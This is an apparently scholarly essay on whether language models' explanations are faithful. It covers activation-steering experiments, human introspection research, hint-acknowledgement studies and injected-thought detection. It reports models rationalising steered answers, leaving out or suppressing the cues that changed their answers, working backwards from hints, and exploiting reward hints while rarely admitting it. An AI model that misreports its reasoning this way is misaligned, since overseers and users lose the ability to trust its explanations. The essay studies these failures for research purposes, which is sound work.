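Cox and colleagues, whose steered model called Lionel Messi a basketball player, used the same method on questions with right and wrong answers. They recorded activations at the colon after "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began, and subtracted the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers. They also used the resulting direction as a probe, which scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, but only between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles.

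Reasoning also helped most on the logic puzzles, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. It made almost no difference on anachronisms. The models seem to have chosen their answers to easy questions before reasoning and worked out more of the harder ones as they wrote. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern in three model families. Steering the models' internal signal that an option was correct made them confabulate reasoning for that option. Reasoning after the fact was less common in step-by-step mathematics.

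Cox and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the answers that steering had made wrong and judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In a random sample of 200 classifications from across the study, the results were:

- 108 had a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which Cox and colleagues call hallucination.
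- 47 had a false premise and a conclusion that did follow, which they call confabulation.
- 40 had true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, which they call non-entailment.
- 5 counted as sound, which must be a mistake by the judge, since sound reasoning cannot lead to a wrong answer.

Hallucination was most common on the logic puzzles and increased with stronger steering. In an earlier version of the study, which tested only Gemma 2 9B, Cox and colleagues had the reasoning for 69 answers to sports questions classified. They counted 34 cases of non-entailment and 31 of confabulation.

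Non-entailment cases, in which the model's stated reasons don't entail its answer, are the clearest examples of confabulation under the causal definition. In one, a puzzle said that limes were the cheapest fruit and asked whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was plausible. The steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest but concluded that the statement was implausible. The fact it cited supports the opposite answer, so that fact is very unlikely to have caused the model's answer. Cases in which the model states a false premise that supports its wrong answer are less clear, because the premise might have helped cause the answer.

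Two effects may have distorted these counts. The vector stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have favoured the letter A or B directly, much as a logit bias would. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the vector off just before the answer. Some of the errors may also reflect general confusion. Strong pushes in random directions flipped up to about half the answers, as guessing between two options would. Pushes along the probe direction flipped more, especially in the larger models, but the high share of hallucination suggests that some of the models had stopped reasoning coherently.

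The same method barely changed the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write and less on an early answer. But steering flipped many of the decisions of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering tests because they thought its mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, needed a different steering technique. The weak effect on GPT-OSS-20B may therefore be due to the method.

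### Whether the model is reporting an altered state

Steering might change what a model believes as well as what it answers. In an earlier version of their paper, Cox and colleagues considered whether pushing a model towards "plausible" makes it believe that Messi plays basketball. If so, a model that writes this down is reasoning faithfully from a false belief the experimenter gave it.

Cox and colleagues argued against this by comparing steering towards "implausible" with steering towards "plausible". Steering towards "implausible" could work by making the model deny whatever it would normally accept, but steering towards "plausible" requires false premises that fit together. To make "LeBron James took a penalty kick" plausible, the model has to claim that James plays soccer, that penalty kicks are part of basketball, or that both belong to a third sport. Steered models did produce such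 premises, across many sports. The researchers concluded that the models were more likely planning their reasoning to support the answer.

Their published examples allow a simpler explanation. Gemma correctly wrote that De'Aaron Fox plays basketball, then that a bicycle kick is common in basketball. It correctly wrote that Adam Thielen plays football, then that getting on base is common in football. Gemma would produce both premises without any planning if it tended to accept that an action belongs to the sport just mentioned, and a vector for plausibility might well create that tendency. In the later version, Cox and colleagues themselves interpret their vectors as general concepts, such as "impossible", whose activation determines the answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) goes further and treats steering as a change in the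 model's prior belief in a concept.

A direct test would be to leave the vector on and ask the model only which sport Messi plays. If it answers "basketball", the vector has changed its belief, and the premise accurately reported that belief. If it answers "soccer", the model probably produced the false premise to fit the conclusion. A second test would be to switch the vector off after the model states the false premise. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the premise was a real cause of that answer, and the model's explanation is incomplete, like that of Delgado's patient if he really did hear a noise.

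A changed belief is a less convincing explanation of the tool calls. The steered model in the Baby Shark example still had correct information about what the tool did, and the model identified the obstacle in all 48 override cases. Steering seems to have changed its inclination to use a tool more than its beliefs about the request. A faithful report would be something like "I am drawn to calling the tool, although it doesn't fit", but the model described the call as correct. Cases of invented support are harder to classify, because a model that assumes a missing value may have come to treat that value as what the user wanted.

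In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered reasoning models' internal record of the request. The models sometimes responded to the true request by falsely claiming that the user had changed their mind. An accurate report of the altered record would include the wrong request, but not a change of mind that never happened.

A push of twelve times the natural difference between the averages may put a model in a state that doesn't correspond to any belief it could normally have. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to shrink the vector to the size of the change a suitable prompt makes and see whether it still works. The weakest push in the tool experiments was four times the difference between the averages, and on When2Call it flipped only 3% to 16% of decisions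 when the models reasoned first. Most of the rationalised flips therefore come from pushes well outside the normal range.

### Whether a judge can recognise an invented reason

Comparing runs with and without the steering vector is enough to show that the vector caused the flips. Deciding how a model justified a flip requires a judge. Unsteered models also misread requests and assume things nobody told them, so reasoning invented to support a forced decision may look exactly like ordinary weak reasoning.

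The two judges in the tool experiments disagreed on 7% to 38% of responses, depending on the model, test set and direction. The highest rate was for GLM-Z1-9B pushed towards tool calls on BFCL. Of those 38 disagreements, 16 were between confabulated support and constraint override, which are hard to separate when a model mentions an obstacle and then assumes it away. Two judges guessing among six categories would agree 1 time in 6, and the actual agreement was far higher. Esakkiraja and colleagues put the probability of chance agreement at 1 in 36, but that is the chance that both judges pick one particular category.

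The two judges could agree and still be wrong, because they could share a bias. Their instructions told them which response was steered and in which direction, which may have led them to look for rationalisation. Fluent reasoning could instead lead them to miss it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning led weak judges to overrate wrong answers, and that good but misleading reasoning could fool strong judges too. In *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers deleted steps from sound reasoning, and the judges in that study rated what remained as more complete than it was. A judge with this weakness could easily miss a gap like the one in the baby Shark argument.

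GPT-5-mini, the judge in Cox and colleagues' study, was also somewhat inconsistent. When it classified the same 200 responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label and changed 13 of the 47 confabulations to hallucinations. Some of its labels are also debatable. A steered Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters called "telling on people" appropriate because it is a form of whistleblowing. GPT-5-mini marked this as a false premise, but it could just be a generous reading of a vague phrase. The same Qwen model reversed a clue in a logic puzzle, taking "Mel finished above Ada" to mean that Ada finished above Mel. The judge labeled this a confabulation too, but the model got about a third of such puzzles wrong even without steering.

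To separate the effect of steering from ordinary error, researchers could compare the steered responses with the models' natural mistakes. When2Call records the right decision for each request, so they could collect an unsteered model's wrong tool calls and mix them with steered ones. The judges would then sort them all without knowing which were steered. If the natural mistakes contained invented support just as often, inventing support would be how these models justify any bad tool call, steered or not.

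## Slanted prompts and the influences that explanations leave out

A model can quote a slanted prompt, unlike a steering vector, which never appears in the transcript. Yet models often fail to mention the remark or pattern that changed their answer. People similarly leave out influences they can see, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why.

### Stockings and detergents

The stocking experiment comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Fifty-two passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, and they chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied it to avoid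 looking silly.

Another of their experiments is closer to a slanted prompt, because the influence consisted of words that people could remember. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then asked them to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the intended answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

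When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the number the pairs had probably influenced, which they estimated from how often students who hadn't seen the pairs gave the same answer. The ratio ranged from 0% to 244% depending on the word. At 244%, more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced, so people who report an influence may also be wrong about what affected them.

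Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories of behaviour common in their culture, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows supports this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant, then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people who had not read the file guessed what effect such details would have.

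The women's and outsiders' estimates were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were right about the ratings of intelligence, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 with the true effects. The women's reports about themselves had almost no relation to the true effects on ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was (correlations between −0.31 and 0.14), and the outsiders did no better. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

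In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that no research programme was continuing this work, and resumed it using choice blindness. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the conclusion, arguing that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas introspection concerns the decision process itself. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but not of the shoppers' explanations, since answering "why did you choose it?" means making a claim about causes.

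### When people's reports are reliable

In the best-known reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report information that they paid attention to and that is still in short-term memory. When asked about anything else, people have to infer the answer, and may get it wrong. Ericsson and Simon therefore favoured having people think aloud as they work, or questioning them about a specific decision immediately afterwards. In one card-sorting study they cite, participants said where they would put each card before placing it, and the placement differed from what they had said on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

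Ericsson and Simon objected that many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed had asked for information that participants never had. Someone who read one version of a file cannot remember why they reacted differently from people who read another version, because they never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon also thought that most of the questions came too late. That objection doesn't fit the stocking experiment, where the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people announced a choice. But the shoppers had probably paid no attention to position as a reason, so Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts that they would not report it.

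A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and the model can still access a cue in the prompt while it writes, which rules out forgetting. But the model may lack information about how the cue affected its output, much as the students remembered "ocean-moon" without knowing that it had made them think of Tide.

### Worked examples whose answer is always (A)

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models leave out such influences. A prompt often begins with a few worked examples that show a model how to answer. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in these examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as (A). They then asked the model a new question and had it reason step by step. This invented item shows the idea:

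| Part of the prompt | Without the slant | With the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Which is larger? (A) a cat (B) a horse. Answer: (B) | Which is larger? (A) a horse (B) a cat. Answer: (A) |
| Worked example | Which is hotter? (A) steam (B) ice. Answer: (A) | Which is hotter? (A) steam (B) ice. Answer: (A) |
| Worked example | Which is faster? (A) a snail (B) a hare. Answer: (B) | Which is faster? (A) a hare (B) a snail. Answer: (A) |
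| New question | Which weighs more? (A) a litre of cooking oil (B) a litre of water | Which weighs more? (A) a litre of cooking oil (B) a litre of water |

The right answer to the new question is (B). Suppose a model answers (B) without the slant but (A) with it, explaining that oil is thicker than water and so must be heavier. Its explanation contains a false claim about oil and leaves out the row of (A)s.

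Barez and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options and justified whichever answer the model had given. Both models are now very old. The pattern was also hard to report because no sentence in the prompt states it. Like the position of the stockings, it influences a choice without looking like a reason for it. Later studies have mostly used cues that are easier to quote.

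### Counting admissions

These studies run each question with and without the cue, and keep only the questions where the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. The acknowledgement rate is the share of those switches in which the model's explanation mentions the cue's influence.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with four options. For each question, the researcher picks a wrong option that the model did not choose, adds a line such as "A professor believes the answer is C", and asks again. If the model switches to the professor's option on 240 questions and acknowledges the professor's influence in 60 of those explanations, the acknowledgement rate is 60/240, or 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 760 questions because the model did not adopt the suggested answer.

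Some of the 240 answers might have changed anyway, since models do not always answer the same way twice. Suppose that another 40 answers moved to one of the two options that nobody had suggested. If random changes are equally likely to land on any of the three new options, about 20 of the 240 switches were random and the cue caused about 220. Even if all 60 admissions came from those 220, the rate would rise only from 25% to 27%. The correction matters more when a cue is weak and random changes make up much of the total number of switches.

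A high acknowledgement rate can also mislead. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* that a model could score 100% by repeating the whole prompt in every explanation. To rule this out, the researcher also has to check the questions where the model's answer did not change. If the model mentions the professor in a quarter of those explanations too, the reader can't tell from a mention whether the professor mattered.

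### What reasoning models admit

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this design to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to write long reasoning before answering. The cues included a suggestion from an expert and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. Barez and colleagues report that Claude acknowledged the cue in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports three more findings from the same study. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Rewarding the models for correct outcomes raised the acknowledgement rate only modestly before it levelled off. When that kind of training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

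Young then tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using six kinds of cue that each pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, not counting switches under one cue that only reordered the options. Young measured in two ways whether the models acknowledged the cue. In the first, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the model's reasoning depended on the cue. In the second, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and had three other models vote on any reasoning where the search found nothing.

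| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
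| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 counted 69.7% of all switches as acknowledged. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's size made almost no difference to it.

The two measures differ most for the professor's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not think that their reasoning relied on the opinion. They had apparently noted it and then argued for the answer as if they had reached it independently. Similarly, many of the students who memorised word pairs remembered the words but denied that they had an effect. Mentioning the professor at least gives readers a clue to the influence, but the model has still misdescribed how it reached its answer.

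Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judging criteria for an admission were broader. Acknowledgement rates are therefore hard to compare across studies. Differences between models within one study are more informative because the cues and the judge are the same.

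Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are scarce. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that the model used such clues much less often than its predecessors, and hardly ever in some settings. Researchers can't test whether a model discloses a cue's influence if it ignores the cue, and Anthropic later wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness. That was too pessimistic, since newer Claude models still switch to suggested answers, though less often when the suggestion is wrong. Developers also now often publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit a cue that the full reasoning mentions.

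### Reasoning and final answers

Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the cue but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models recognise the cue's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their final answers.

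"Suppress" may be too strong a word. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply might contain little more than a letter and no reasons. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue in 79.9% of its final answers, so the gap also depends heavily on how a model writes its replies. To test whether models hide the cue, one would have to count only the final answers that give reasons and check whether they give other reasons instead of the cue.

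Even if they do, those reasons would not be confabulations as defined earlier, because the model had already written down the real cause. But someone who reads only the final answers misses most of the influences that the reasoning reveals.

### Whether the model could have mentioned the cue

When neither the reasoning nor the answer mentions the cue, the model may have had no access to the cue's influence, or it may have had access and left it out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", which is a good reason not to read too much into an omission.

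Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tried to find out which omissions a model could have avoided. They tested three small models with three cues: a professor's opinion, a tag containing the answer, and black squares beside the right option in the worked examples. For every pairing of model and cue, the reasoning omitted the cue in at least 80% of the answers that switched after the cue was added. They then drew 128 responses to each question, kept those that switched, and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. If 2 out of 10 such explanations mention it, the chance for three picked at random is 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 0.53.

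With 16 explanations from Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9. For the tag and the squares, extra explanations hardly raised the chance of a mention for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the models' failure to mention the professor is often incompleteness, meaning that an explanation compresses a complicated process and has to leave something out.

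The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance of finding at least one mention can never fall as the number of explanations grows. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 of them would include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16), but a person who read a single explanation would find no mention of the professor 87% of the time. The judge was also poor, since only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones.

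Gemma sometimes reports the professor's opinion, so complete lack of access cannot explain why it usually doesn't. The small models might, however, be unable to report the tag or the squares at all. But Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, mentioned all three cues more often as the number of explanations grew, so it is possible in principle for a model to report them.

### Whether the stated reasons did any work

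Even if an explanation omits the cue, the reasons it gives may have helped cause the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by combining prompts and reasoning from different runs. Suppose a model gives the professor's answer a probability of 0.10 when it sees the plain prompt followed by the reasoning it wrote for that prompt. If adding the professor's opinion to the prompt but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, the cue has a direct effect of 0.20. If the plain prompt is instead combined with the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the professor's opinion, and the probability is 0.50, the cue has an indirect effect of 0.40 through reasoning that never mentions it.

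With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every task. This means the professor's opinion changed which arguments the models wrote, and those arguments then helped change the answer. By the definition used here, such an explanation is incomplete but not confabulated. The same is true of the false premise about Messi if it helped produce the wrong answer. With the tag, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, and the written reasons had less influence on the answer.

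These are averages, and some individual explanations look much more like confabulation. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced silent reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than a fifth of cases in many settings, and in about 60% in one. In the remaining cases, the model gave the same answer without the stated reasons, although it had not given that answer without the cue. Barez and colleagues describe a clear example in which the prompt included a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but an analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing the intermediate value 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

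Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting an influence doesn't prove that an explanation is false. But a user checking a plausible argument about chemistry still needs to know that the model made it because a professor had named the answer, even if the argument then helped produce the model's answer. Barez and colleagues similarly reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

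### Whether the cue counts as good evidence

A professor's opinion is evidence, and a model that knows little about a question may be right to follow it. Search results are evidence too, and developers train models to trust them. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added the sentence "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]" to trivia questions, with a wrong answer in place of X. In seven of the eight models they tested, this overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open-weight models, a tentatively worded suggestion had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most. A model weighing evidence would behave roughly this way, although these models gave far too much weight to a bare assertion.

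Kumar and Chopra also found that models process endorsements from sources and users differently. In Qwen3.5, removing an activation direction associated with sources lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points, while removing the direction associated with users lowered it by only 10.8. Removing the user direction had the larger effect on agreement with a wrong user. A model's tendency to adopt suggested answers therefore involves more than one process, and its failure to mention different cues may also have more than one cause.

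If a model treats a cue as good evidence, that justifies switching its answer but not misreporting why. The model could say "The source gives this answer", and if it invents an argument about chemistry instead, it has misreported why it changed its mind. In Young's experiment, the acknowledgement rate was higher for a stolen answer key (79.4%) than for the professor (53.9%). One would expect the reverse, since a professor is a respectable source and a model might have learned not to mention a stolen key. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

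So these models do not seem to have learned a general rule of hiding improper influences. Perhaps they comment on whatever is unusual in a prompt, and an expert's opinion is not unusual. But Young's message about the answer key also included an instruction to use the information, which may have led the models to comment on it. The models could therefore have responded differently to the two cues partly because of how the cues were worded.

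To test whether a model follows the professor because it treats the professor's judgement as evidence, an experimenter could add that the professor picked the letter by rolling a die. A model that was weighing evidence should then keep its original answer. If it still switched, the evidence could not justify the switch, and the experimenter could count how often the model's explanation mentioned the professor's influence. Testing whether models have learned to leave such influences out would require comparing versions of one model saved before and after the suspected training. If the later version followed the cues as often but mentioned them less, the training would be the likely cause.

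## Can a model tell that it has been interfered with?

Unlike a slanted prompt, steering adds nothing to the text, so a model can report it only by detecting a change in its own processing. To explain a steered answer correctly, the model has to detect the change, identify it, and recognize that it caused the output. If the model fails at any of these, it may confabulate. A model that detects nothing will give its usual sort of reasons, and one that detects a change it can't identify may guess. A model that identifies the change correctly may still mistake it for its own idea, as Claude did with "bread".

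### Injected thoughts

To test noticing and naming, Lindsey told Claude models in advance that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. Lindsey then asked whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Each injected vector represented one of 50 randomly chosen words and stayed on from just before the question until the end of the reply.

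The vector was still on during the reply, so it could push the model into writing the word, and the model could then notice the odd word in its own text. A reply therefore counted as a success only if it made sense, named the concept correctly, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. One reply failed because it denied any injected thought, described the model's state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then added "wait, that's odd".

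Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two thirds of the way through the layers. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although some variants trained to avoid refusals gave many. A claim of detection from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial was weak evidence against one. If every failure was a denial, a denial lowered the chance of an injection only from 50% to about 44% (0.4/0.9).

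The model usually did not report weak injections. Strong ones made the concept dominate its output, so that with "vegetables" it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and still stronger ones produced garbled text. Sometimes the model denied an injection in a reply that still reflected the concept, as when it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

Even the successful replies contain claims that nobody can check. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, the model correctly connected it with shouting but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey thinks such details may be embellishments suggested by the prompt.

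The advance warning also helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Models in most steering experiments get no warning, so given this result, it is unsurprising that they don't mention the vector.

### Noticing without naming

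Lindsey's score combines noticing an injection with naming the injected concept, so it doesn't show how much the two rates can differ. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding incoherent replies, Qwen claimed to detect between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without injection. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, even though the grader accepted related words.

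Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases where it named the wrong concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words, whatever concept the experimenters had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the injected vector makes it more likely to say that word.

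Three further experiments support these claims. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the concept word, which helped it name the concept more than it helped it notice the injection at every layer. In the second, they switched the vector off before Qwen replied. This barely changed how often Qwen claimed detection, but when the injection was in the later layers, it mentioned the concept much less often. In the third, they measured how far into the reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, while correct names came later, about 43 words in at one layer, perhaps because the vector takes time to override Qwen's habit of saying "apple".

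The same gap appears in models that process images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, some newer than Opus 4.1. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts, compared with 9% of random vectors, but named only 3.3%. The newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported 28% and named 6%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

Gemma-3-27B was the exception. It reported 44.7% of injections and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. When the researchers applied the same vector but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept 3.3% of the time. They argue that steering alone therefore can't explain how it named the concept. However, Lederman and Mahowald found that small changes in the wording of such a request can greatly change the answer. Without any steering, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a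 word" but 2.1% when asked to name the first word that came to mind. A baseline that used several wordings would be more convincing.

A model can also name an injected concept without having noticed the injection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes giving two models, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and the start of a sentence that would name it. The injected word was the most likely next token for 49 of 101 words in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. The paper notes that this doesn't show that either model would have detected the injection unprompted.

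Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. On their reading, people get a real signal that something has happened, then invent an account of what it was. The invented part fits well, because "apple" is a default answer, much like the reason given by students who had memorised "ocean-moon" and said they named Tide because it was the best-known detergent. The signal fits less well, because neither those students nor the stocking shoppers showed any sign of noticing something unusual.

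### How a "yes" arises

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma-3-27B detects an injected thought. They worked with features, which are components of a layer's activity that researchers can measure and adjust separately. Some features in the later layers, which they call gates, are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many weaker features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it. These reduce the gates' activity, and if they reduce it enough, the model says it detects a thought.

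Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates' levels. Returning the main gates to their undisturbed levels during injections cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from an injected run into an undisturbed one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept relied mostly on other, later layers, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting an injection and naming its concept are separable abilities.

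The ability seems to be a by-product of training for other purposes. Before assistant training, Gemma produced reports of an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced when the ability appeared in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, using versions its developers had published from each stage of training. It appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which a model is trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Pairs on any one subject were enough to produce at least some of the ability.

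Training also seems to suppress this ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn in training to deny having thoughts, and so deny injected ones too. Removing this direction had the opposite effect in Nguyen and colleagues' prefill experiments, probably because the models there were judging the text rather than their own state.

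Gemma improved even more when Macar and colleagues trained a single extra vector for the task. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in training, with no false alarms. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) cautions that high accuracy after fine-tuning may come from a learned shortcut instead of access to internal states.

### Detections that never reach the answer

A model may register an injection and still output a denial. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a vector only while it processed and cached the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about an injection. The text of the exchange was fixed, so steering could not add odd words to it, and only the cached state held any trace of the vector.

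When asked directly, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. From about layer 48 of 64, "yes" became more probable after an injection than without one. The difference was largest around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar rise and fall in replies where the models they tested denied an injection.

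Better prompting brought some of this signal into the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one, a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Filler text of the same length had little effect. But the same document lowered the accuracy of another model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 75.2% to 37.9%.

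Qwen did as well or better when the question was vague. When asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached a balanced accuracy of 68% to 84%, depending on the accompanying document. This question may be easier, since a model could answer it from the strength of the concept without recognising that it had been injected. Qwen also did about as well when the researchers falsely said they had retrained its weights as when they truthfully described the injection, so it apparently could not tell what kind of interference had taken place.

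The cached state also contained information about which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice near the last layer. With the most favourable prompt, the correct choice had a probability of 99.9% for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth, but the model never picked cats or bread. Across all nine concepts, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a maximum of 3.17 (log₂ 9).

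This looks like a counterexample to the view that detection carries no content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept's effects can persist in the cached state without the model recognising them as an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The cached state held the information needed for a correct report, but it is unclear whether the model could use that information to report on itself.

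### Correcting an answer mid-sentence

Models occasionally react to steering without being asked about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested five models by asking them to explain everyday and academic subjects while a vector pushed them towards an unrelated topic. When asked how to calculate probability, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, with a stray reference to optics.

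Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so restarting was not just routine. Telling the 70B model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

A further control suggests that the model restarts because it reads its own off-topic text, which any reader could see was a mistake, and not because it is aware of the vector. The researchers took the off-topic openings of responses that had corrected themselves and gave them to the same model with no steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison, and its corrections succeeded much more often. The steered model's remark about a mistake also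 wrongly attributes to the model an error that the vector caused.

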